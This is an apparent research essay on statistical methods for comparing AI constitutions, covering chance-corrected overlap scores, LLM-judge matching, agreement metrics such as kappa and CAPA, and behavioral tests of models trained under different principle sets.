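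*Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) used both approaches to compare themes identified by AI models and by human experts. Under the first measure, a human theme counted as covered even if its content was spread over several AI themes. The second measure, a Jaccard index, included only matches that covered more than half of the theme's original meaning. A human theme split evenly among three AI themes would therefore count as fully covered under the first measure and missing under the second.

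Many-to-one matching rewards vagueness. A lenient judge could match almost everything in Anthropic's constitution to the fourth public principle, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Editing can make this worse. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that when rules for robots were amended automatically, they tended to converge on similar, general concepts. If the same happened to two sets of principles for a chatbot, they would look more alike after each round of editing, even though the public's choices hadn't changed.

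We could instead split every principle into single ideas before matching. Huang and colleagues arrived at their 95 this way, with two people splitting the statements independently and then discussing their differences until they agreed. This removes most of the problem but makes the score depend on where people divide the text. The score would depend on this even more for Anthropic's current constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), a document that favors broad values and good judgment has replaced the short rules of 2023, so anyone matching it against a public list would first have to decide what its separate principles are.

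### A matching score with a correction for chance

The closest worked-out statistics come from feature selection, where two nearly identical variables are much like two wordings of a principle. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, start with the exact overlap between two selections and add an adjustment for similar items. For two sets, their measure is

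$$SMA(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B| + \mathrm{Adj}(A,B) - E}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|} - E}$$

Here $E$ is the average of $|A\cap B| + \mathrm{Adj}(A,B)$ for random selections of the same sizes. The score has the same structure as Kuncheva's index, but $E$ has no general formula because it depends on which items are similar. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it by averaging over 10,000 pairs of random selections. With more than two runs, the scores for all pairs of runs are averaged.

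They define the adjustment in four ways, all of which apply only to items that the two sets don't share exactly:

- The matching variant uses the size of a maximum one-to-one matching.
- The greedy variant uses the number of pairs that greedy pairing finds, which is never larger.
- The counting variant counts the items in each set that have at least one similar item in the other, and takes the smaller of the two counts. This is never smaller than the maximum matching.
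- The mean variant resembles the counting one but adds up average similarities instead of whole items.

Taking the smaller count avoids an error in an earlier measure, which averaged the two directions. That measure could give its top score to a large set and a much smaller one if every item in the large set was similar to something in the small one. For example, a constitution with twenty versions of "be truthful" could count as a perfect match for one with a single version.

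To compare the variants, Bommert and Rahnenführer used seven features, divided into one group of three and two groups of two. Features in the same group had a similarity of 0.95, features in different groups had a similarity of 0.1, and the threshold for treating features as similar was 0.9. Seven features have 2⁷ = 128 possible subsets, so they could calculate every measure for all 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs. The four variants gave almost identical values. An older extension of the Jaccard index, the only measure in the comparison without a correction for chance, differed strongly from all the others. Selections from four real datasets showed the same pattern.

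In the first test, the matching, greedy and counting variants had to give the same result, so their agreement is not very informative. Greedy pairing could never miss a match because all the features in a group were similar to each other. The counting variant can exceed a maximum matching only if one set has more items from one group, the other set has more from another, and both sets include items from both groups. This requires two groups of at least three features, and the test had only one group that large. The agreement on real data is better evidence, though strongly correlated features probably form fairly tidy groups too.

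Constitutions can easily have the pattern that the test left out. Suppose one set has three principles about truthfulness and one about harmlessness, and the other has one about truthfulness and three about harmlessness, all worded differently. Every principle has a similar one in the other set, so the counting variant finds four matches, for a matched Jaccard index of 1. A maximum one-to-one matching finds only two, for an index of 0.33. As with optimal transport, the lower score is better only if repeating a principle gives it more weight in training. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates because they were concerned about this possibility.

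Bommert and Rahnenführer recommend the counting variant because it was much faster on large datasets. Speed hardly matters with a few thousand pairs of principles, and reporting both variants would be more useful.

Bommert and Rahnenführer draw all their random selections from one common pool, so menus A and B need the same adaptation as Kuncheva's index, with each random selection drawn from its own menu. E1 and E2 now count as a sixth shared statement, which raises the expected number of matches from 1.95 to 6 × (5/8)² = 2.34. The observed number is four and the maximum is five, so the score is

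$$\frac{4 - 2.34}{5 - 2.34} = 0.62$$

| Pairs accepted besides exact matches | Jaccard | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| E1 with E2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| E1 with E2, R with N | 1 | 1 |

Random selections would produce four or more matches about 7% of the time, and three or more exact matches 24% of the time. The correct pairing therefore makes the result easier to distinguish from chance. The last row shows that the correction does not protect against a wrong pairing.

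Item-by-item matching can also miss sets that are equivalent as a whole but not principle by principle. In a constitution, "give both sides of political questions" and "never volunteer a political opinion" might together have the same effect as "be politically neutral", although neither is equivalent to it alone. Bommert and Rahnenführer mention a similar problem in feature selection, where different sets of features can contain exactly the same information but every existing stability measure would treat them as unstable. They left this problem out of their work and noted that finding all such sets can be computationally intractable.

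Matching is also difficult because principles with different meanings can favor the same responses. In a check for *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions, a small language model chose the intended response 90% of the time when given the principle that the question was written to test. It still did so 77% of the time when given a principle written for a different question, mostly because that principle also applied. Principles also affect one another when a model has to combine them into a single decision, and *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that the written list may not specify how to combine them.

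### Who decides which principles match

Everything so far depends on judgments about individual pairs of principles. Cosine similarity is a poor source of these judgments because it handles opposite stances badly. The alternatives are human coders, entailment models and language-model judges.

People don't agree perfectly on how similar two statements are either. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2020) cites a dataset of 3,595 pairs of sentences from arguments, labelled by similarity. People scored an F1 of 78 on it, compared with 65 for the best comparable model at the time. When Jo and colleagues used that model's embeddings to find matching statements on a debate website, the search often returned statements that were only on the same topic.

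People agree more on more clear-cut tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 between humans judging the accuracy of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance in the same way as Kuncheva's index. The language models that judged most like humans scored 0.78 to 0.82.

Correcting for chance agreement is essential when coders match two constitutions, because nearly all the pairs are obvious non-matches. If two coders each found 40 matches among the 4,350 pairs but had only 20 in common, they would agree on 99% of the pairs, but kappa would be 0.50. It would be simpler to report that each coder found half of the other's matches.

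Entailment models have an advantage in theory, because they can show that one principle is more demanding than another, and many can also flag a contradiction. But Frias's mixed results with instructions suggest that they aren't yet reliable enough.

Large language models have produced the best measured results. Kim and colleagues tested eight automatic judges on 164 pairs of criticisms that they had labelled using experts' comments. Two embedding models matched the labels on 77% and 81% of the pairs, even with thresholds tuned on those same pairs. Six language models matched them on 89% to 93%. When the language models chose among four labels, from "different target" to near-paraphrase, their accuracy was 80% to 84%.

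Principles are shorter than criticisms of scientific papers and come with less context, so these numbers may not carry over. The most similar task is probably in *Legal Rule Induction* (2025), where the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged whether differently worded legal rules were logically equivalent. The researchers reviewed its judgments by hand for 114 rules.

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three language models checked whether reviews had caught errors that the researchers had planted in papers, and the correlations between their verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel judged whether other complaints in the reviews were genuine, without an answer key, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Deciding whether two principles match is somewhere between these two tasks, because both texts are available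 but there is no answer key.

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false matches when it has to compare every pair. GPT-5.4, the judge that Kim and colleagues chose, recognised 87.1% of the true matches (its sensitivity) and 96.8% of the non-matches (its specificity). If it did equally well on the 4,350 pairs from the two constitutions, and 40 of them really matched, it would find about 35 of the 40 and add about 138 false matches. A maximum matching would make this worse by using as many of these matches as it could. If the false matches were scattered at random, they would be enough to give most of Anthropic's 58 principles a partner.

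In practice, there would probably be fewer false matches, because more than a quarter of the non-matching pairs in the test were criticisms of the same part of a paper, which are harder to tell apart than two random principles.

Kim and colleagues correct their totals with a formula from epidemiology. If the judge labels a share $p$ of the pairs as matches, the estimated true share is

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

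In the example, the judge would label 4.0% of the pairs as matches, and the formula would recover the true 0.9%. But when matches are this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. Assuming a specificity of 98% instead of 96.8% would raise the estimate from 40 matches to about 100. Kim and colleagues had the same difficulty with pairs of human reviewers, whose criticisms matched in an estimated 3.4% of cases (confidence interval 0 to 7.7%). The formula also corrects only the total, so it can't show which of the roughly 170 labeled pairs are real matches.

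A person could read 170 pairs in an afternoon, so it makes sense to have the model produce a shortlist and people check it. The system in *MARG* (2024), which generates reviews of scientific papers, works in two stages, though a model does both. GPT-4 first reads two full lists of comments and proposes matches. It does this five times, with the order shuffled each time, because its answers vary. In a second, slower step, the model examines each proposed pair separately. For constitutions, people could do the second step, ideally without knowing which menu each principle came from.

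### Equivalent, broader, narrower or opposed

A coder who can only answer yes or no must decide whether a principle against sexual harassment "matches" one against harassment in general. Recording how the two are related is more informative. NIST, the US standards agency, has a scheme for mapping one document onto another with five labels: equal to, subset of, superset of, intersects with and not related to. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a NIST approach that can record relationships between concepts at different levels of detail.

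Comparing constitutions requires a label for contradictions, which NIST's five labels don't include. The first three rows below are fairly clear, but the last is debatable.

| Public principle compared with Anthropic's | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Least threatening or aggressive | The same words |
| Narrower | Least likely to be seen as sexual harassment | Least insulting, harassing or hateful |
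| Broader | Least invades privacy | Least private information belonging to others |
| Opposed | Most likely to go along with questions "without filter" | Most unobjectionable if shared with children |

Researchers can use these labels to compute a strict score that counts only equivalent pairs and a lenient one that also counts broader and narrower pairs. The difference between the two scores shows how much the measured similarity depends on granularity. Researchers should report coverage in each direction, because a rule against all harassment covers a rule against sexual harassment, but not vice versa.

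Opposed pairs need a separate count because overlap scores don't distinguish opposed principles from unrelated ones. If the public had selected J, the principle about humor, instead of N from menu B, the matched Jaccard index would still be 0.67. Both cases have four equivalent pairs, but only the actual result also has an opposed pair, R and N.

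## Comparing how models behave under each set

To measure how often a model would answer differently because of R and N, we can put the same prompts to two versions of it, one for each principle set. Labeling R and N as opposed doesn't measure this.

Training one copy of the model on each set, as Anthropic did, most closely imitates real use. Writing each set into the model's instructions takes less compute. Showing the model two ready-made responses to each prompt and asking which one fits the principles better, as Anthropic's training method does, takes even less.

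Some evidence suggests that putting a constitution in a model's instructions can substitute for training the model on it. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models compare one another's answers against a constitution, then converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 1,426 on a constitution about being loving. A copy with that constitution in its instructions scored 1,579, and a copy trained on it scored 1,573. The result covers only one model and one constitution, and two versions with nearly the same rating could still answer many prompts differently.

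### Equal averages, different answers

The direct measure is the share of prompts on which the two versions do the same thing. If $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are their decisions on prompt $i$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i^A = y_i^B\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the decisions match and 0 if they don't. With free-text answers, someone first has to sort them into categories, such as refusing and answering.

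Many comparisons report only each version's average score on a test, which puts weak limits on how often the versions agree. Suppose every question has two possible answers and two versions get shares $a$ and $b$ of the questions right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement can be anywhere from $|a+b-1|$ to $1-|a-b|$. Agreement is lowest when their mistakes overlap as little as possible.

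In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, language models proposed principles that might explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, then used those principles to predict other choices. Two models produced very different constitutions from the same data. DeepSeek v3.1's included principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included principles about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. On choices that neither model had seen, DeepSeek v3.1's constitution predicted 65.7% correctly and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 66.0%.

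With those accuracies, the two sets of predictions could agree on anywhere from about 32% to nearly 100% of the choices. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 55%. So the matching accuracies don't show that the two constitutions lead to the same predictions. The team picked this pair because the accuracies matched, so it shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are. The team also used a different model to apply each constitution, so any difference in the predictions could come from the models instead of the principles.

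A model's answers can also change between training runs on the same task, even when its average accuracy stays about the same. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, five times on each of 13 tasks. They varied only the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. On a set of yes/no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but two runs gave the same answer only 94.8% of the time. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68%, and two runs gave the same answer 79% of the time.

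### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement between two versions needs the same correction for chance as agreement between two coders. If each version refuses 5% of prompts, and there is no connection between which ones they refuse, they still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\,p_B(k)$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_A(k)$ is the share of version A's decisions that fall in category $k$. With observed agreement of 95% and chance agreement of 90.5%, kappa is (0.95 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) = 0.47. If the task is to choose between two responses in a balanced order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $2P_o - 1$.

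Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed another correction, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), for tests with correct answers. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions, so high accuracy inflates their agreement. Kappa isn't suited to multiple-choice tests, because option "A" means something different in every question and its overall frequency is meaningless. CAPA therefore calculates chance agreement from accuracy. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and each question has $m$ options,

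$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

The second term assumes that the models spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options. The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. CAPA combines $c_{obs}$ and $c_{exp}$ in the same ratio as kappa, $(c_{obs}-c_{exp})/(1-c_{exp})$.

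The correction can be large. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, compare two lists of six answers that are right on the same five questions and wrong in different ways on the sixth. Kappa is 0.71, but a version of CAPA for open-ended answers gives only 0.45, because it discounts the matches expected between two lists that are mostly right.

Constitutions pose a different problem, because many of the prompts that matter have no correct answer. Whether a chatbot should discuss illegal drugs, the point on which R and N differ, is one example. Using version A's decisions as the answer key would not solve this. Version A's accuracy would be 100% and version B's would be its agreement with A, so the expected agreement would equal the observed agreement, and CAPA would be zero however similar the two versions were.

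Goel and colleagues rejected kappa for their own purpose partly because it comes from surveys of people, which have no correct answers. For the same reason, kappa suits a comparison of constitutions, as long as the categories mean the same thing on every prompt, as "refuses" and "answers" do. Goel and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of kappa that needs no answer key. It takes $P_o$ from CAPA's observed agreement and calculates $P_e$ from each model's average probability for each category.

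Comparing probabilities rather than most likely decisions helps with borderline cases. If one version refuses a prompt 51% of the time and the other 49%, their most likely decisions differ, although the versions hardly do. At 99% and 51%, their most likely decisions match. But with probabilities, even identical versions don't reach full agreement. Two copies of a model that refuses a prompt 70% of the time will make the same decision only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The score between versions A and B is therefore hard to interpret without the score of each version against itself.

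### What benchmarks missed

Huang and colleagues made the best-known behavioral comparison of two constitutions. They trained one model on the public's 75 principles and another on Anthropic's own list, which shares roughly half its concepts with the public's. Everything else was the same, including the data, settings and random seeds. The models date from the time of Claude Instant 1.2, so the scores are of historical interest, but few later comparisons have controlled the training so closely.

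| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first two rows show that the choice of constitution made almost no difference to the model's general ability. Neither test was meant to measure values, so these rows contain almost no information about them.

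The last row is ambiguous. Raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues label the result "Harmfulness" in the table, but in the text they call the same numbers harmlessness scores and then say that people found the model with Anthropic's principles "slightly more helpful". That model was a little more harmful than the other if the table is right, and a little less harmful if the text is right. The gap of 22 Elo points is small either way, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues describe it as only just significant.

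Two other tests did show differences. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it, the model with the public's principles was less biased on all nine social dimensions. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys, the same model scored two to three points lower for every political group, so its answers resembled Americans' opinions less even though Americans had chosen its principles. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which would fit the public's emphasis on impartiality. Resemblance to the public is therefore a poor test of whether a constitution is working, since a model can follow the public's principles without sharing its opinions.

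The differences were easier to see when two members of the team wrote prompts to bring them out. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained at length why scientists consider it real, while the other model refused to answer. The model with the public's principles was also more likely to argue against legalizing murder, which the other was more likely to avoid discussing. Because the team designed these prompts to expose differences, they don't show how often an ordinary user would notice any.

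*Beyond Preferences* measured a similar contrast. The team trained copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on two constitutions of ten principles each. The first came only from people's choices between responses. The second also drew on the reasons people gave for their choices and on their general statements about how AI should behave. The two models scored almost the same on the benchmarks. The first scored 62.1% on MMLU and 42.7% for accuracy on BBQ, and the second scored 62.4% and 42.3%.

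The team then gave both models 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and researchers labeled the themes in the responses. The model trained on choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other model. It tried to reduce harm or redirect the user in 37% of its answers, while the other did so in 75%. The constitutions had appeared interchangeable on the benchmarks.

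Comparing constitutions one principle at a time can miss a preference for one of them as a whole, as happened in the same work. When 51 people read both constitutions in full, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and values for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles without knowing which constitution they came from. Their ratings were about the same for both, though principles from the less popular constitution scored higher on fairness. The likely explanation is that people can see what a constitution leaves out only when they read all of it. One participant chose the more popular constitution because it was the only one to address false or harmful information.

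### Principles or training noise

Huang and colleagues kept the random seeds the same so that any difference between their models would be due to the constitutions. That rules out some causes, but it doesn't show that the content of the principles made the difference. A new constitution changes the training data, and even a trivial change in the data can lead to a slightly different model. With one run per constitution, we can't tell whether rewording a few principles without changing their meaning would also have moved the bias scores.

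Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how large such effects can be. They trained two small models on two ordinary sets of instructions, repeated each run with five seeds, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, models with the same data and settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, though some of that spread came from chance in generating the answers. This shows that a gap of two or three points between single runs, like the one on OpinionQA, needs to be compared with the variation between repeated runs. The nine-point spread is not an estimate of the noise in Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic's models were much larger and were trained with a different method.

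Lower bias on all nine dimensions is weaker evidence than it appears, because all nine scores come from the same two training runs and one lucky run could lower them all together. The chance of that result would be 1 in 512 if each dimension were an independent coin toss. The result on harmful suggestions in *Beyond Preferences* is harder to explain as noise, since the gap of 26 points is almost three times the largest that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. But that comparison also had only one model per constitution.

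The remedy, as with rankings, is to repeat the runs and compare agreement between the sets with agreement within each set. Training three models on each set gives six pairs of models with the same principles and nine pairs with different ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds to check whether training randomness affected models' biases, and explained that such comparisons are rare because training large models is expensive.

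Putting the principles in the instructions avoids repeated training, but it doesn't remove all the noise. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single trained model five times, with the usual amount of randomness in its answers, the measured harmfulness still varied. Repeating each prompt several times measures this variation and takes little computation.

### The executor's share of the result

How the executor handles conflicting principles can determine whether the two sets in the small example appear to differ at all.

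Suppose a user asks what happens if someone mixes two illegal drugs, and the executor has to choose between explaining the danger and declining to discuss it. T (be truthful) and H (discourage self-harm) both favor explaining, and the principles about privacy and mistakes don't apply. Set A also contains R, which favors declining, while set B contains N, which favors explaining. If the executor takes a majority vote of the principles, explaining wins two to one under set A and three to none under set B, so the contradiction between R and N doesn't affect the decision. If the executor instead follows the most specific principle that applies, it declines under set A and explains under set B.

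*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* measured how much this matters, using three datasets of people's choices and six language models.

| What was compared, with the principles unchanged | Same decision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A language model and a majority vote applying one constitution | 73.4% | 0.47 |
| Two different models applying one principle | 72.2% | 0.44 |
| One model applying one principle twice | 80.5% | 0.61 |

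The kappas assume chance agreement of 50%, which follows from the design because the team included every pair of responses in both orders. The last two rows cover only cases where both verdicts treated the principle as relevant. (The paper's summary gives 73% for different models, but that is the figure for a refined set of principles.)

About eight points of the disagreement, the gap between the last two rows, come from using another model. The rest comes from inconsistency within a single model, whose verdict changed almost a fifth of the time. Refining the principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78.4%, but hardly changed agreement between different models.

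We therefore have to test two constitutions on the same model to attribute a difference in behavior to the principles. Even then, the size of the difference may apply only to that model. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models instructions based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, or a short "first, do no harm" prompt. They also ran each model with no constitution. The models responded to 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 broader questions about medical ethics. The other nine models scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of four values: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good (beneficence) and justice.

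On the clinical dilemmas, the distance between the two professional constitutions varied enormously from model to model:

| Model | No constitution | AMA | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.58 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

The AMA and WHO constitutions would appear equivalent in a test of Phi-4 alone but far apart in a test of Llama-3-8B alone. The WHO constitution was the best choice for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on all four values. It is implausible that the WHO's guidance opposes all four, so the model probably handled the instructions poorly. On the general ethics questions, the WHO constitution raised Llama-3-8B's score slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72.

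The averages also hide differences between values. Phi-4's overall scores under the two constitutions differ by 0.01, but its scores for justice differ by 0.10, at 1.52 and 1.62. The average score for beneficence was already 1.89 out of 2 without a constitution, which left little room for improvement under either one. If most measures in a comparison started this close to the maximum, almost any two constitutions would look alike.

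Language models that grade the answers can introduce errors. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the scores of several judges. The rank correlation with ratings by three people was 0.59 for a single judge and 0.76 for the panel, close to the 0.79 between the people themselves.

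The choice of model matters less when the instructions are very different. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, such as a utilitarian and a Taoist, and found that the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. Two constitutions chosen by the same public will usually be much more alike than a utilitarian and a Taoist, so the model could well explain a larger share of the variation between them.

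### How the prompts set the answer

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a constitution affects the ratings. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the American thinker Russell Kirk, and the team rated all five models under every version. The standard deviation of each model's rating across the five versions was at most 16 Elo points, and no model seemed to benefit from being rated under the constitution it had written.

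This is reassuring about differences like the one between E1 and E2, which share a source and differ only in wording. It is weaker evidence about behavior, because only the judges saw the constitution, not the models that answered the prompts. The judges rated the models similarly under the five wordings, but a model given each wording might not act the same way. The test also doesn't cover two menus that lead to different principles.

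Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. Under a single constitution about kindness, Claude 4 Sonnet was 62 points ahead of Grok 4 on questions from Reddit but 99 points behind it on prompts that volunteers had written for chatbots.

For menus A and B, the choice of prompts can produce almost any result. Suppose 2% of the prompts are about illegal drugs, that the version with R always refuses them and the version with N always answers, and that the two versions behave identically on everything else. They agree on 98% of prompts overall and on none of the prompts about drugs. If half the prompts were about drugs, overall agreement would be 50%. In general, if topic $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the prompts and the versions agree on a share $a_t$ of them,

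$$\text{overall agreement} = \sum_t w_t\,a_t$$

The principle sets affect $a_t$, but whoever assembles the prompts chooses $w_t$.

If 2% of prompts are about drugs, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Noise also makes the difference harder to detect. If repeat runs of one set agree on 95% of prompts, and the two versions agree equally often on everything except drugs, where they never agree, their overall agreement is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%. With 500 prompts, each of these percentages has a sampling error of about one point, so a careful analyst could easily attribute the gap to chance. The difference is much easier to see on the drug prompts alone, where repeat runs agree 95% of the time and the two versions never do.

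Kappa doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, one version refuses all 20 about drugs and the other answers them all, while both refuse the same 30 prompts on other subjects and answer the rest. Kappa is then 0.74, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. For the 20 drug prompts alone, kappa is 0, the value for chance-level agreement, even though the two versions never agree. Kappa can reach -1 only if each version refuses half the prompts and answers the other half. On a single contested topic, the plain agreement rate is easier to interpret.

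A useful comparison needs two groups of prompts. The first should reflect what people usually ask, so that the overall figure shows how often users would encounter a difference. The second should cover each principle that appears in only one set, with enough prompts to report agreement for each principle separately. For R and N, these prompts should include both requests for instructions and questions from worried parents, since a model might treat the two differently. Reporting only the second group would exaggerate the instability, because its prompts cover the topics on which the sets are most likely to diverge.

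### Behavior or text as the final test

There is a strong case for making behavior the deciding measure of similarity, because principles affect people only through what a model does, and most users will never read them. Comparing behavior also avoids much of the difficulty of matching principles. If models that follow E1 and E2 give the same answers, nobody has to decide whether the two principles are equivalent. A contradiction between R and N can also show up in the models' answers even if an encoder scores the two as near-synonyms.

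However, the participants in a public process voted on statements, not on a model's answers. They can read 75 principles in a few minutes and check whether the list reflects what they chose, but no one can check a model's answers to every possible prompt. A developer may also keep the constitution and replace the model that applies it. A contradiction that makes no difference today could then start to matter, as the varied results in *MedConstBench* suggest.

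A more basic objection is that two versions of the model may behave alike because neither constitution affected them. They would then agree perfectly even though the public's choices had no influence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether their models followed the principles, so finding no difference on a test could mean either that the constitutions agreed on the matter or that neither had much effect.

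The text should therefore come first in judging whether the menu changed what the public decided, and a contradiction between principles should still count even if models behave identically under both sets. Behavior is the better guide to whether the change matters to users. A difference well beyond the repeat-run baseline is good evidence that the two sets are not interchangeable for that executor. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are interchangeable, because it can also occur when a model ignores its instructions, the prompts miss the contested subject, or scores are already near their maximum.

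Two control runs can narrow down the explanation. The first gives the model no constitution, as Yang and colleagues did. The second reverses one principle, for example by replacing R with N in set A and keeping the other four principles the same. If the model's answers about drugs don't change, agreement between sets A and B on drugs shows only that the model isn't responding to the principle.

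## When the metric hides or exaggerates instability

The similarity between the results from menus A and B ranges from 0.43 to 1, depending on the metric.

| Metric | A against B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of support levels | 0.999 | Statements on only one menu |
| Spearman's rho | 0.8 | Statements on only one menu, size of leads |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | Statements on only one menu, size of leads |
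| Exact Jaccard index | 0.43 | Meaning, order, size of leads |
| Jaccard index, correct matching | 0.67 | Order, size of leads, whether unmatched principles conflict |
| Jaccard index, careless embedding match | 1 | Order, size of leads, stance |

The first three rows use the same votes on the same five shared statements, but only rho and tau fall noticeably after the one-point swaps. The correlation would stay above 0.99 even if menu B reversed the order of T, H and V and the order of M and J, because the gap between those two clusters is so wide. Rho falls less than tau because it squares the distance each statement moves, and four one-place moves add little compared with the long moves in a complete reversal.

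Tau (0.6) and the exact Jaccard index (0.43) are fairly close, but they fall below 1 for unrelated reasons. Near-ties lower tau without affecting the Jaccard index, and statements that appear on only one menu do the reverse.

In the last two rows, the correct matching removes a difference that is only in the wording, and the careless matching also removes the only real difference between the two sets.

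An organizer could pick scores from this table to argue either that the menu made no difference or that it changed most of the outcome. Both arguments need premises beyond the scores.

### "The score is high, so the menu did not matter"

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If the menu had changed anything important, the score would have been clearly lower.
2. The score is well above what random selections would get.
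3. The score compares the things that the conclusion is about.
4. Therefore, the menu changed nothing important.

The careless matching of A with B is a counterexample to premise 1, since it gives a perfect score to two sets that contradict each other about drugs. Similar cases occur in speech recognition. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes an error metric for that field, tested transcripts that had lost the word "not". BERTScore, a popular similarity measure based on embeddings, still gave them scores between 0.95 and 0.99. One that reversed which flight a traveler wanted scored 0.97.

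Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a more extreme failure in measures that compare the internal representations of neural networks. They took the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions in which its activity varies), starting with the least important. As a baseline, they used the distance between two networks that differed only in their random seed. With CKA, one of the most widely used measures, they had to delete 97% of the components before the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded this baseline. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the representation had dropped from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gets 50%.

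Premise 2 fails when the scoring method itself produces high numbers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reexamined evidence that neural networks represent the world more alike as they grow. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger networks have more layers, and the best of many comparisons is higher than the best of a few, even between unrelated networks. Wider layers also raise some scores by chance. When the paper corrected for both effects, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared, although networks still agreed on which items were close neighbors.

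The nearest-neighbor score for principles has the same weakness. It takes the best match for each principle, so a longer constitution looks more similar to any set compared with it. Suppose the cosines between unrelated principles are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best match for a principle will then average about 0.42 in an unrelated set of five and 0.54 in an unrelated set of 75.

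Gröger and colleagues' remedy is stricter than subtracting the average chance score. They shuffle the data many times to break any real relationship, find the score $\tau_\alpha$ that only a small share $\alpha$ of the shuffles exceed, and set everything up to that point to zero. For a similarity $s$ with a maximum of 1, this gives

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau_\alpha}{1-\tau_\alpha}\right)$$

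For menus, drawing random selections is the equivalent of shuffling. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the critical Jaccard index for A and B is 0.43 for exact overlap and 0.67 for correct matching. The observed scores equal these critical values, so both calibrated scores are zero. Two menus of eight statements, with five selected from each, are so small that only near-perfect overlap can be distinguished from chance.

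Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook because the calculation can be correct even when the premise is false. For example, the Jaccard index of 1 for the five shared statements is evidence about how the two samples judged those statements, but not about whether the two principle sets are the same.

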